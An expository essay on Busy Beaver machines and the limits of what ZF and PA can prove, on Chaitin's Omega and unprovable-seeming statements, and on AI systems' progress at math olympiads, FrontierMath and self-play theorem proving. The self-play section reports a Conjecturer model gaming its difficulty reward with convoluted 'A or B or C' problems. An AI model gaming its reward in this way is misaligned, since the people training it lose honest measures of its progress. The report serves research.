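| 16 July 2025 | 549 | Andrew J. Wade | none |
| 19 August 2025 | 432 | Andrew J. Wade | none |
| 11 October 2026 | 335 | Jeff Ketchersid | none |
| 13 October 2026 | 254 | Mira, using ChatGPT | Ketchersid, using Claude |
| 19 October 2026 | 230 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT | written with GPT and Claude |
| 21 October 2026 | 215 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | written with Claude |

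Ligocki considered the machines down to 432 states about equally believable, but warned that any of them could contain minor bugs because the programming is so technical. He did not think anyone had looked into formally verifying them.

### Four records in ten days

On 5 September 2026 a Mathstodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), asked AI companies to "pour money into" shrinking this machine. BusyBeaverWiki reports that Mira, a Twitter user working with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, claimed a machine with 387 states on 22 September, one with 314 on 24 September and one with 256 on 30 September. The wiki does not count these claims as records, but it does count the 254-state machine that Mira produced in October, which came with a formal proof.

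The record fell from 432 states to 215 between 11 and 21 October. Programmers had taken nine years to get from 748 to 432. People used ChatGPT to find two of the four new machines, while Claude mainly contributed proofs in Rocq. The wiki credits Reshetnikov with the 215-state machine and mentions Claude only for the proof.

One way to reduce the number of states was to choose a simpler theory. The 230-state machine searches for a contradiction in a different theory, which is consistent if and only if ZFC is. This theory, theHigherGeometer noted, seems to consist of a single template for producing axioms. A machine can use any theory, however strange its axioms look, as long as somebody proves that its consistency is equivalent to ZFC's. Such substitutions make it harder for a reader to see what the machine is testing, so a checked proof matters more for these machines than it did for O'Rear's.

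On 5 November, BusyBeaverWiki still listed 215 as the record for ZF.

### A 192-state machine for another set theory

On 16 November 2026 a contributor called svennik-alt-account used GPT-6 Astra to find a 192-state machine that halts if and only if New Foundations (NF) is inconsistent. The philosopher W. V. Quine proposed this set theory in 1937, and avoided Russell's contradiction by restricting which conditions can define a set. A condition is allowed only if you can assign a level to each of its variables so that wherever "x is a member of y" appears, y is exactly one level higher than x. "x is not a member of x" fails this test because x would have to be one level above itself. Unlike ZF, NF has a set of all sets.

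For decades nobody knew whether NF was consistent. Randall Holmes and Sky Wilshaw proved that it is, and leanprover-community's *New Foundations is consistent* presents the proof in Lean.

The 192-state machine doesn't lower the bound for ZF, which would take a machine that runs forever without ZF being able to prove it. The November bulletin of BusyBeaverWiki, which theHigherGeometer quotes, describes a proof that NF is no stronger than a theory of types. That theory starts with infinitely many individuals and adds sets of individuals, sets of those sets, and so on. ZF can construct all of these by taking an infinite set and repeatedly forming the set of all its subsets. It can therefore prove that the theory of types is consistent, that NF is consistent, and that the machine never halts.

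GPT-6 Astra supplied the idea for comparing NF with the weaker theory, and Claude Fable 5.2 turned it into a Lean proof. The argument differs from Holmes and Wilshaw's. The search for a smaller machine also produced a new theorem about set theory, because an intermediate step in the proof shows that NF can be interpreted in a variant that allows memberless objects besides the empty set.

The new machine does lower the bound for PA. NF contains ordinary arithmetic, so if PA could prove NF consistent, it could also prove its own consistency. PA therefore cannot prove that the 192-state machine runs forever, so PA's threshold is at most 192.

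### Where might the threshold be?

Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that the threshold is much lower. BusyBeaverWiki's *Busy Beaver Frontier* lists his two conjectures, that ZF cannot prove the value of BB(20) and that PA cannot prove the value of BB(10). In June 2025, after the record for six-state machines had jumped to enormous towers of tens, Aaronson wondered in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* whether ZFC might already fail to settle the value at 7, 8 or 9 states. A reader, Joshua Zelinsky, asked why he did not go down to 6, pointing out that extremely fast growth is one known way for a statement to become independent of a system.

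The new six-state record is only weak evidence for this. ZF can in principle prove that any halting machine halts, however long it runs. The record shows that six states are enough for very complicated behaviour, but the threshold depends on machines that never halt, and nobody has shown that there is even one six-state machine that ZF cannot settle.

Shrinking the present machines further may not be enough to reach 20 states. In February 2026 Matthew House adapted Wade's 432-state machine to other theories. BusyBeaverWiki reports that one version, with 372 states, runs forever, but PA cannot prove that it does. Another version, with 493 states, also runs forever, and ZFC plus a large cardinal axiom cannot prove it. Replacing the axioms of ZF with a much weaker set removed only 60 states, and including a much stronger axiom added only 61. This suggests that most of the states handle logic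 and check proofs, which any direct search for contradictions has to do.

A 20-state machine would probably have to work differently, perhaps by testing a simple statement about whole numbers that turns out to be as strong as the consistency of ZF. The known machines that test Friedman's statements have far more than 20 states. Even if such a 20-state machine is already on a list of holdouts, proving that ZF cannot settle it would require assumptions beyond ZF.

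### Going beyond ZF

If ZF is consistent, no reasoner can use it to prove more than the first 214 Busy Beaver values, however much time and ingenuity they have. Going further requires new axioms. For the 215-state machine, the obvious one is Con(ZF), the statement that ZF is consistent, which immediately implies that the machine runs forever.

Lean, a proof checker that mathematicians already use, is strong enough to settle the 215-state machine. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) proves the consistency of ZF in Lean's type theory, assuming only that every statement is either true or false. Together with a proof that the 215-state machine halts only if ZF is inconsistent, this shows that the machine never halts. The result still requires trust, because Lean's full rules are as strong as a large cardinal axiom. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that Lean proves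 the same statements about whole numbers, and about sets of them, as ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. Lean therefore also stops settling Busy Beaver values at some number of states, and a machine that searches for a contradiction in that stronger theory gives an upper bound on that number.

A Busy Beaver value could serve as an axiom. BusyBeaverWiki credits Oscar Cunningham with observing that PA, which is far weaker than ZF, could prove ZF consistent if it had the true value of BB(215) as an extra axiom. The proof would only require calculating that many steps of the 215-state machine and finding it still running. This is not a practical way to learn that ZF is consistent, since nobody could write out BB(215) or follow the calculation. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) uses the same idea to replace separate consistency axioms for different theories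 with a single family of axioms about Busy Beaver values.

Accepting Con(ZF) would not be enough to determine BB(215). Mathematicians would still have to work out whether every other 215-state machine halts, including copies of Antihydra with 209 unused states. Nobody knows whether resolving Antihydra requires a new axiom or only a new idea for a proof from the standard ones.

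## Can a better reasoner make use of all this room?

Mathematical questions differ widely in how much greater ability helps a reasoner answer them, if it helps at all. Some have a structure that a good idea can exploit, as the idea of inductive sets does with Boolos's inference. Others seem to be answerable only by long calculation, and some statements may be true without having any proof.

### A calculation that insight shortened

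Scott Aaronson's son, then eight, asked which powers of 2 a person can double without carrying. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 32 and 1,024 work, because none of their digits is above 4. Aaronson (2026) conjectures in *The Trevisan Award and the Decimal Digits of Powers of 2* that there are no others.

Checking any one power takes only calculation. Writing out every power up to 2^n and checking all its digits takes about n² steps, since the numbers get longer as n grows. Stopping at the first digit above 4 reduces this to about n steps. The mathematician Greg Kuperberg then noticed that many powers need no inspection. From 2 onwards, the last digits repeat in the order 2, 4, 8, 6, so half of the powers end in 8 or 6 and always need a carry. Looking at one more digit from the right splits each surviving case into five and eliminates about half of the results. A search that does this takes about n^0.569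 steps. Paul Crowley used it to check every power up to 2^(10^21) in 40 minutes on a 128-core machine. This took on the order of a trillion steps, while one step per power would have taken a billion times as many.

So a task that seemed to need only speed had a structure that a good idea could exploit. Mathematicians can rarely prove that a calculation has no shortcut, so calling a question "pure calculation" usually means nobody has found one yet. Checking individual powers, however quickly, cannot show that 1,024 is the last example.

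### Omega

Gregory Chaitin, who applied information theory to logic in the 1970s, found the clearest cases in which reasoning from fixed axioms stops helping. The program-size complexity of a string of 0s and 1s is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million 0s has low complexity, but most strings have no such pattern. Short programs are so few that, at any given length, fewer than one string in a thousand can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

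*Exploring Randomness and The Unknowable* (Raatikainen, 2001) states Chaitin's theorem, which says that every axiom system has a finite limit c such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has complexity above c. Chaitin based the proof on a paradox about "the smallest positive whole number not definable in fewer than thirteen words", a phrase that defines the number in twelve. Suppose a program searches the theorems of a sound system T for one of the form "string s has complexity above n", and prints s when it finds one. The program must contain the axioms of T, the instructions for searching, and the number n. Writing n takes only about log₂ n bits, so for large n the whole program is shorter than n bits. If it printed a string, that string would have complexity below n, and T would have proved something false. So T proves no such theorem for large n, even though nearly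 all long strings have high complexity.

In 1975 Chaitin defined a single number, Ω (omega), that concentrates the same difficulty. It is defined for a programming language in which programs are strings of 0s and 1s and no complete program is the beginning of another. If a coin toss decides each bit until the bits form a complete program, Ω is the probability that this process produces a program that halts. *The Halting Probability Omega* explains that a halting program of K bits contributes 1/2^K to Ω. If the only halting programs were 0 and 110, Ω would be 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625, which is 0.101 in binary.

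Anyone who knew the first N binary digits of Ω could settle the halting problem for every program of up to N bits. They would run all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and add each program's contribution to a running total when it halted. Eventually the total would reach the number given by the N digits. If a program of up to N bits halted after that, it would add at least 1/2^N, making Ω larger than those digits allow. So any program of up to N bits still running at that point must run forever.

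Since no program solves the halting problem, none can compute all the digits of Ω. Chaitin also proved that any sound formal system can determine only finitely many of them. His *The Limits of Mathematics* gives an explicit limit for a version of the programming language Lisp that he designed. If an N-bit program can list all the theorems of a system, the system determines at most N + 2,933 digits, even if they are scattered. A short new axiom such as Con(ZF) adds little to N, so it barely raises the limit. Raising it by a million digits would take about a million bits of new axioms. In this sense each further digit has to be assumed, which *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega* describes as "table look-up".

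Two reasoners with the same axioms have the same ceiling, however clever they are. Even a reasoner who was given a few thousand digits could not use them in practice, because the time the total takes to reach the N-digit value grows faster than any function a program can compute.

### Is anything true for no reason?

Chaitin drew much wider conclusions from Ω. In his Scientific American article *The Limits of Reason* (2006), he argued that Ω ends the hope of a complete mathematics "in which every true fact is true for a reason". Torkel Franzén criticised Chaitin's account of incompleteness in a chapter of *Gödel's Theorem* (2005), as Zach notes in a review. The Finnish philosopher Panu Raatikainen had already published detailed objections.

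Chaitin had written that more complex axioms can prove more. Raatikainen answered with the example of an enormous, irregular collection of axioms of the form n < n + 1, each for a particular number n. The collection is very complex, but the single axiom "x < x + 1 for every x" proves more. The axioms of set theory are also short, and they support nearly all known mathematics.

Raatikainen (2000), in *Algorithmic Information Theory and Undecidability*, also showed that the number of digits of Ω a system can determine depends on the choice of programming language. A simplified version of his construction uses a language in which the one-bit program 0 lists the theorems of ZFC forever, while 10, 110, 1110 and the next billion programs in this pattern all halt immediately. Ω then begins with a 0 followed by more than a billion 1s, and ZFC can easily prove this. Chaitin's theorem still holds,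 because its constant, which was 2,933 for Chaitin's Lisp, would be over a billion for this language. The number of digits a system can determine is therefore a poor measure of how much its axioms contain.

Raatikainen replied to the claim about reasons by arguing that a digit of Ω is 0 or 1 because certain programs halt and others do not, which is a perfectly good reason. He also denied that Ω is an extreme case. Adding to PA every true statement of the form "all numbers pass this mechanical check" gives a theory that determines every digit of Ω, though it is not a formal system, since no program could list its axioms. This theory still cannot prove the Paris–Harrington theorem, which mathematicians prove without much trouble by using infinite sets. So how far a truth lies beyond a particular system does not indicate how hard it will be for people to prove.

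These objections seem right, but the theorem about Ω still holds. Better reasoning from the same axioms makes no difference on infinitely many definite questions. But these questions are about the digits of Ω, which Chaitin constructed for this purpose, and it is much less clear whether anything similar happens with questions people would ask anyway.

### Dyson's powers of two and Conway's sequence

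In *What Do You Believe Is True Even Though You Cannot Prove It?*, Freeman Dyson (2005) proposed a candidate that a child could understand: the reverse of a power of two is never a power of five. For example, 131,072 is a power of two, and its reverse, 270,131, is not a power of five.

Dyson believed this for statistical reasons. Four powers of two and two powers of five have ten digits. There are nine billion ten-digit numbers, so if the digits were random, the chance of a match at this length would be about eight in nine billion. The chance falls quickly at greater lengths, and he put the total for all powers of two above a billion at less than one in a billion. Smaller powers are easy to check.

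Dyson also thought the statement has no proof. A proof would need some non-random property of the digits, and if they have no relevant one, the statement is true "just because the odds are in its favor". As of May 2026, Aaronson still listed it among conjectures that nobody had any idea how to prove.

In *On Unsettleable Arithmetical Problems*, Conway (2013) looked for true statements that set theory cannot prove, and started with one he could construct. A player has a whole number and a fixed list of 24 fractions, and repeatedly multiplies the number by the first fraction on the list that gives a whole number. These moves can imitate any computer program. With a suitable starting number, the game searches for a contradiction in ZFC, as the 215-state machine does in ZF, and reaches 1 only if it finds one. So if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that the game never reaches 1. John Rickard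 later reduced the list to seven fractions.

Conway suspected that far simpler rules behave like this without anyone designing them to. In his favourite example, an even number n is followed by 3n/2, and an odd number n by the whole number nearest to 3n/4. Starting from 8, the sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45, 34. Different numbers always have different successors, so the sequence can repeat only by returning to 8. After 200,000 steps it has passed 10^5000. Conway considered it obvious that the sequence never returns, but he believed that nobody could prove it, because there is a tiny but positive chance of a return among enormous numbers and no apparent reason to exclude one. By 2012 a similar argument had convinced him that the Collatz conjecture is very probably unprovable too. Antihydra almost certainly runs forever, and this may also be unprovable.

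Dyson mentioned a case that weakens this kind of argument. Reversing a number leaves the sum of its digits unchanged, and a number is divisible by 3 exactly when that sum is. The reverse of a power of three is therefore divisible by 3. No power of two is, so a power of two never reverses to a power of three. The argument from random digits works about as well for powers of three as for powers of five, so someone who didn't know the digit-sum rule could have wrongly called this statement unprovable on the same grounds.

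Conway noticed that the sequence through 82 at one point fell by a factor of more than 75,000, over a stretch where the statistical model predicted a rise by a factor of about 500,000. He admitted that this "casts some doubt on the probabilistic arguments" he had given as evidence. No one has shown that Dyson's statement, or Conway's claim about 8, is independent of ZFC. Proving either one independent would also show that it is true, as with Goldbach's conjecture.

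Mathematicians can sometimes turn a statistical argument into a proof. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. His method estimates how many such sums there should be, much as if the primes were scattered at random, and then shows that the error is smaller than the estimate. This works because the expected number of sums is large. Dyson's statement is harder to approach this way because it requires a count of exactly zero, so a single chance exception would refute it.

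The question about carrying shows the same gap. A power of 2 doubles without a carry exactly when the next power has only even digits, so the question is equivalent to asking which powers of 2 have only even digits. *Notes on the Finiteness of Powers of Two with All Even Digits* (Dumitru, 2025) studies a related system with an adjustable starting point and proves that the starting points giving infinitely many examples have total length zero. The actual powers of 2 correspond to one particular starting point, which could in principle be an exception.

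Some questions about digits can still be answered. James Maynard proved in 2016 that for any digit from 0 to 9, infinitely many primes do not contain that digit. Primes are much more common than powers of 2, which makes them easier to study with methods like his.

### New but impossible to learn from

Hughes and colleagues require an open-ended system to be both novel and learnable, and their exact definitions of these terms help explain why an endless supply of patternless truths would be of little use. They imagine an observer who tries to predict later items in a sequence from earlier ones. The sequence is novel if, however much the observer has seen, some later item is always harder to predict than the ones before it. It is learnable if seeing more of the sequence always improves the observer's predictions of later items.

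A television showing random noise fails this test. The observer learns how often each brightness occurs, and after that no frame is harder to predict than any other, so novelty ends. If someone keeps switching to channels with arbitrary new kinds of noise, the sequence stays novel, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

Digits of Ω, released one at a time, resemble ordinary noise. An observer soon learns to treat each digit as a coin toss, and later digits are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If the digits instead arrive in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each block is harder to predict than the last, so the sequence is novel. But no amount of study of the earlier blocks helps predict the later ones, so the sequence would supply new truths forever without being open-ended.

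The definition depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues compare a mouse, an engineering student and a superintelligent alien looking at a series of aircraft designs. The mouse cannot learn from the designs, the alien finds nothing new in them, and only the student finds them both new and learnable. Greater ability can therefore make a sequence either more or less rewarding. The digits of π look like noise until an observer recognises them and can calculate each one, after which they are no longer surprising. However, no computable method can predict the digits of Ω better than guessing in the long run.

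Memory also limits how much a reasoner can learn. A person who reads increasingly complex Wikipedia articles keeps learning until they begin to forget the earlier ones. Someone who has forgotten what a derivative is, for example, will struggle with an article on the chain rule. A reasoner with a larger memory could keep learning from the same articles for longer.

### A coin-tossing argument for the Riemann hypothesis

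Dyson and Conway assumed that they could recognise from the outside a truth that has no proof. The history of the Riemann hypothesis is a good reason to doubt this. The hypothesis can be stated using the Möbius function μ(n), which is 0 if a square larger than 1 divides n. Otherwise, μ(n) is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. So μ(10) = 1, μ(30) = −1 and μ(12) = 0. Let M(n) be the sum μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(n). The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly if, for every ε > 0, the size of M(n) is at most some constant times n^(1/2 + ε).

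If someone tosses a coin n times and counts +1 for heads and −1 for tails, the total is typically about √n in size, and with probability 1 it stays within the bound just given. The French mathematician Arnaud Denjoy observed that the Riemann hypothesis would therefore be almost certain if the values of μ behaved like coin tosses. Like Dyson's argument, this makes the hypothesis very likely without suggesting how to prove it.

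Littlewood (1962), in *The Riemann Hypothesis*, thought the hypothesis false and could find "no imaginable reason why it should be true". In 1968 I. J. Good and R. F. Churchhouse offered the apparent randomness of the Möbius function μ as a reason. In *Thoughts on the Riemann Hypothesis*, a 2003 column for the Mathematical Association of America, Chaitin asked, "What if there is no proof?" He proposed adopting the hypothesis as a new axiom because of its consequences, as physicists accept a law, but acknowledged that most mathematicians thought they just had to work harder. They were right, since Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records complete machine checks of the proof.

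Fermat's last theorem had a similar history. There are about N³ ways to choose x, y and z up to N, and x^n + y^n − z^n ranges over about N^n values. So the expected number of accidental solutions of that size is about N^(3−n), which shrinks quickly once n is 4 or more. Chaitin admitted that he had believed the theorem was unprovable, according to *Meta math!* (2005), Plus's review of one of his books. Andrew Wiles then proved it through a connection with elliptic curves and modular forms. As Aaronson points out, the proof had nothing to do with the statistical argument.

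These two cases show that a good argument from chance is no evidence that a statement lacks a proof, but they do not show that most statements of this kind have proofs. Mathematicians had proved close analogues of the Riemann hypothesis decades earlier, so it was never an isolated curiosity. The Möbius function also differs detectably from a series of coin flips. Andrew Odlyzko, who had computed many zeros of the Riemann zeta function, said in 2000 that the argument of Good and Churchhouse fails some important tests. The digits of powers of 2, by contrast, seem to pass every standard test of randomness, and Aaronson finds it very hard to see how problems about them could connect to anything deep.

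### How much of the room is usable?

Counting every truth equally is a poor way to measure what a better reasoner can achieve, because it gives a digit of Ω the same weight as the Riemann hypothesis. By that count, a better reasoner can reach almost no truths. Any given system leaves all but finitely many digits of Ω undecided, and it can prove only finitely many strings to be patternless, although nearly all strings are.

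It is more useful to ask whether there will always be another question on which being more capable helps a reasoner. Turing's halting theorem guarantees this in a weak sense, since for any program that never gives a wrong answer about halting, a better one answers one more case. But the better program may just have the extra answer stored in it, like a digit of Ω that somebody added as an axiom. Nobody has proved that improvements must continue to come from understanding.

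The evidence that mathematicians will keep finding usable structure is historical, and it is fairly strong for the questions they choose to ask. Kuperberg's shortcut and the individual proofs about five-state Turing machines both used structure in problems that had seemed to have little or none. Mathematicians tend to choose questions that connect to what they already understand, so this record probably overstates how often insight would help with a question picked at random. A large share of the questions people care about therefore seems to have usable structure, though nobody can say how large.

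A more capable reasoner will also spend some effort on statements that have no proof. It cannot rule them all out in advance, because no program can decide in general which statements are theorems. Gödel's disjunction leaves open whether any question is beyond every possible proof, so failing to prove Dyson's statement, even after a very long search, would not show that no proof exists.

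## What happened to olympiads and benchmarks as AI improved?

In July 2024 the best AI systems failed to solve two of the six problems in a competition for school students. By September 2026 they could answer nearly every question in a test that research mathematicians had written to be extremely hard. This is some direct evidence of how much greater ability helps in mathematics, and of how quickly a test can become too easy to be useful. The fixed rules of mathematics contributed to the improvement by letting software check the systems' work.

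### Why fixed rules suit machine learning

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the choices behind the successful attempts more likely. This takes a huge number of scores, and they have to be accurate, because a system trained on faulty scores gets better at earning those scores, not necessarily at the task.

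In most subjects, people have to score a model's answers or train another model to imitate their judgement. Board games are easier, since the rules determine who has won. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero taught itself chess, shogi and Go this way. Proof checkers make this possible in mathematics too. Lean can determine whether a proof written in its formal language is correct, however many attempts there are. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) contrasts this with models that reason in ordinary language, which can produce plausible steps that are wrong. However, people have written far less mathematics in formal languages, so a system has fewer examples to learn from.

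An exact verdict also doesn't help a system improve if it is always the same. If Lean rejects all of a system's thousand attempts at a problem, the system learns nothing about what to do instead. To keep improving, it needs problems that it solves sometimes but not always.

### How AlphaProof learned

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, combines AlphaZero's learning method with a language model, a large neural network trained on text. To get enough practice problems in Lean, its developers trained a version of Google's model Gemini to translate about a million problems written in ordinary language. Some translations were bound to be wrong, but a mistranslated problem is often still a definite statement. AlphaProof practised by trying to prove or disprove each statement, so it could learn from false ones too.

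AlphaProof builds a proof one step at a time. For example, to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n, it could split the goal into two, one for even n and one for odd n, or it could rewrite n² + n as n(n + 1). Lean rejects any step that breaks the rules, and the proof is finished when no goals remain. Most permitted steps don't help, and the number of possible sequences multiplies with every step, so the neural network estimates which steps are promising and the search concentrates on those.

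When the search finds a proof, the training process adjusts the network to favour steps like the ones that worked. The improved network can then prove slightly harder statements, and those proofs become new training material. AlphaProof trained this way on millions of statements in the weeks before the 2024 olympiad.

During the competition, AlphaProof also trained on variations of the problems that it had generated. Rute (2024), writing on a forum for Lean users, relays examples that Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind gave in a podcast. The system might try to prove a statement only for even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some limit. These versions are easier, so some attempts succeed, and each success adjusts the network towards the kind of reasoning the original problem may require. AlphaProof continued until it found a full solution, which took days for some problems.

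David Silver, Google DeepMind's vice-president of reinforcement learning, said that this type of AI "learns by itself and can scale indefinitely", according to a New York Times passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *From Google DeepMind (it’s happening)* (2024). A proof checker removes one obstacle to indefinite progress, the need for human markers, but the system still needs a continuing supply of problems worth practising on.

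### Can a system set its own exercises?

One way to get more problems is to train two models together, a conjecturer that writes statements and a prover that tries to prove them. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) derived conditions under which the prover would keep learning new theorems. They treat theorems as points in a network, where two theorems are linked if any prover of the type being trained would have nearly the same success rate on both. A prover that has mastered one therefore has a good chance of proving the other. The conjecturer finds new theorems by moving at random along the links, and the prover trains on them.

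Their main condition is that no finite group of theorems is too isolated. For a group A, add up the number of links that each member has and call the total d(A). Let b(A) be the number of links from members of A to theorems outside it. There must be some fixed number κ such that, for every finite group A,

d(A) ≤ κ × b(A).

If the theorems form an endless chain, each linked only to its two neighbours, the condition fails. A stretch of n theorems has d(A) = 2n, but only two links lead out of it, so no fixed κ is large enough for every n. If each theorem instead has three links and the network has no loops, a connected group of n theorems has d(A) = 3n and b(A) = n + 2, so κ = 3 works. When the condition holds and the prover learns reliably enough from its practice, the number of theorems it can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Chen and Li assume the condition rather than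 derive it from the structure of mathematics.

A prover can achieve exponential growth by proving trivial theorems, so that growth alone doesn't settle the worry about running out. Chen and Li point out that the prover's collection could consist largely of closely related statements, such as increasingly complicated arithmetic problems. They therefore propose a second measure, which counts every theorem within a few links of one the prover can already prove. If two provers know equally many theorems, the one whose theorems are spread over several areas will usually score higher on this measure. Their improved conjecturer takes this into account when choosing new theorems.

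The problem had already appeared in two earlier systems. In Minimo, which learns from scratch, the conjecturer tended to produce longer statements rather than deeper ones. Another system, STP, needed a filter to remove inelegant conjectures.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, studied what happens when this kind of practice goes on for much longer than in previous experiments. They began with 3,323 problems in Lean, from school to undergraduate level, and tried to solve as many as possible. Three copies of a small model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, served as Solver, Conjecturer and Guide. Each round went as follows:

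1. For every target problem that the Solver had not yet solved, the Conjecturer wrote a related but easier problem.
2. The Solver made eight attempts at each target and each new problem, and Lean checked them.
3. The Solver trained on its correct proofs, but only for problems that it had solved in at most half of its attempts.
4. The Conjecturer trained to write problems that would earn a higher reward, which was the product of two scores.

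The first score measured difficulty. A problem scored zero if every attempt failed or if it was among the easiest 30% of the round. Otherwise, its score was the share of attempts that failed, so a problem that the Solver got right once in eight attempts scored 7/8. The second score came from the Guide, which judged whether the problem was relevant to its target and clearly stated.

The researchers then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Without the Guide, the Conjecturer drifted towards long statements of the form "A or B or C". Over 80% of its problems eventually had this form, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and the problems' conclusions became nearly ten times as long. These problems earned high scores for difficulty, and the Solver could prove many of them, but the extra practice did not help it solve more targets. When the researchers also hid the unsolved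 targets from the Conjecturer, the system did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

In another version, the researchers kept the Conjecturer fixed, a setup that Bailey and colleagues also attribute to AlphaProof, which used Gemini to write variations. The Solver soon mastered the kinds of problem that this Conjecturer could write and had little left to practise on. Practice also stalled when the researchers trained the Solver with another common method. The Solver became so predictable that it solved each problem either every time or never. The Conjecturer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning.

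The full system did much better. After 200 rounds, the small model had solved more of the targets than a related model almost a hundred times its size solved with four attempts at each. The full system also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. But even its progress was slowing. A curve fitted to the results levels off at about 67% of the targets, compared with 65.5% without the Guide. That difference is only slightly larger than the 1.1 points by which the estimates varied when the researchers left out some of the data, so the drift towards convoluted problems is better evidence for the Guide's value than the projected final scores.

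It is hard to tell how much of the remaining third reflects a limit on self-made practice. Translation errors may have made some targets false. The researchers removed those that another model judged impossible to prove, but that model may have missed some. They also kept the model's size fixed and never trained the Guide, and they expect harder problems would require a Guide that learns too. The experiment does show that an exact proof checker is not enough to keep a system improving, because the checker can confirm that a proof is correct but not that the theorem was worth proving.

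### From 28 points to 42

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual competition for students who have not yet started university. Contestants have two sessions, each four and a half hours long, to solve six problems. Each problem is worth seven points, so the maximum score is 42.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, scored a combined 28 points. People first translated the problems into formal language. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the competition, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving the translation. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions under the competition's rules. According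 to Google DeepMind, the result was at the top of the silver range, one point below the threshold for gold, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. The comparison with contestants favors the systems, which took up to three days on some problems.

A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported 35 points, enough for gold. Their models worked in ordinary language, without Lean, so people had to read and mark the proofs. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the IMO's own graders had marked Google's. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's score and said that the graders had found most of the solutions easy to follow (Dawn, 2025). MWN Lifestyle reports that OpenAI had former medallists review its model's proofs and that Google's model kept to the four-and-a-half-hour limit. Both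 models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. Profit's *Google and OpenAI AI models reach gold level scores at math olympiad* records that 67 of the 630 contestants won gold medals and five had perfect scores.

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, the electronics maker Huawei and the social media company Xiaohongshu, announced that their models had solved all six problems from that year's IMO. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* quotes Xiaohongshu's statement that no large language model had previously achieved a perfect score "under the IMO's official judging process". Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*.

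The scores of 28, 35 and 42 rise by one problem a year, which understates the change between 2024 and 2025, when the systems stopped needing human translators and extra days. Further improvement will not show up in the scores, since 42 is the maximum. Six problems are also a small sample, and a system can lose seven points on a single unlucky topic. AlphaProof succeeded on competition problems, but its developers acknowledged limitations on other kinds of difficult problem (Nature Asia, 2025).

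### FrontierMath from 2% to 94%

In late 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, created FrontierMath, a test meant to last longer. Expert mathematicians wrote hundreds of new problems for it and kept nearly all of them private, so that models could not find the answers in their training data. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. The first three tiers range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is at research level.

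A model can reason at length and run computer code before it submits an answer, which is often a whole number or a formula. A program compares the submission with the correct answer and awards one point or none. The test covers much more advanced mathematics than the olympiad but requires no proof. A model can therefore earn the point by calculating some cases and guessing the answer from a pattern, although the authors tried to choose problems where this would be difficult.

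The best scores rose as follows:

| Date | Best score |
|---|---|
| Launch, late 2024 | about 2% |
| After OpenAI's o3 model, December 2024 | 24% |
| End of 2025 | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, spring 2026 | 50% |
| September 2026 | 94% |

The last figure is from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In August 2025, Benjamin Todd, a member of a forecasting panel, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models passed 32% before the end of 2025 and had nearly reached 97% by September 2026, although Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel. Todd gives two reasons that apply to this error. It was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue. Todd had also overlooked that, when a quantity grows by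 a steady percentage, rising from 2% to 4% takes as long as rising from 10% to 20%.

In a survey discussed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median prediction for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%. Progress in 2026 was a much larger surprise. When GPT-5.4 Pro held the record at 50%, the test's creators expected saturation within a year or two, according to Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, but it took only months.

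Changes in the test itself may explain part of the last jump. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, fixed 135 problems and removed 12, so errors had affected 147 of the original 350, or 42%. A model that reasoned correctly would lose the point on any problem with a wrong official answer. If a third of the original problems did have fatal errors, even a perfect mathematician might have scored only about two-thirds, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% was closer to the maximum possible score than it seemed.

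In October 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in math* page reported that models had between them solved 57% of the problems at least once, and estimated that less than 70% were within reach of the models of the time. Epoch AI presented this as a limit on the models, but some of the remaining problems were probably out of reach because the benchmark's answers to them were wrong.

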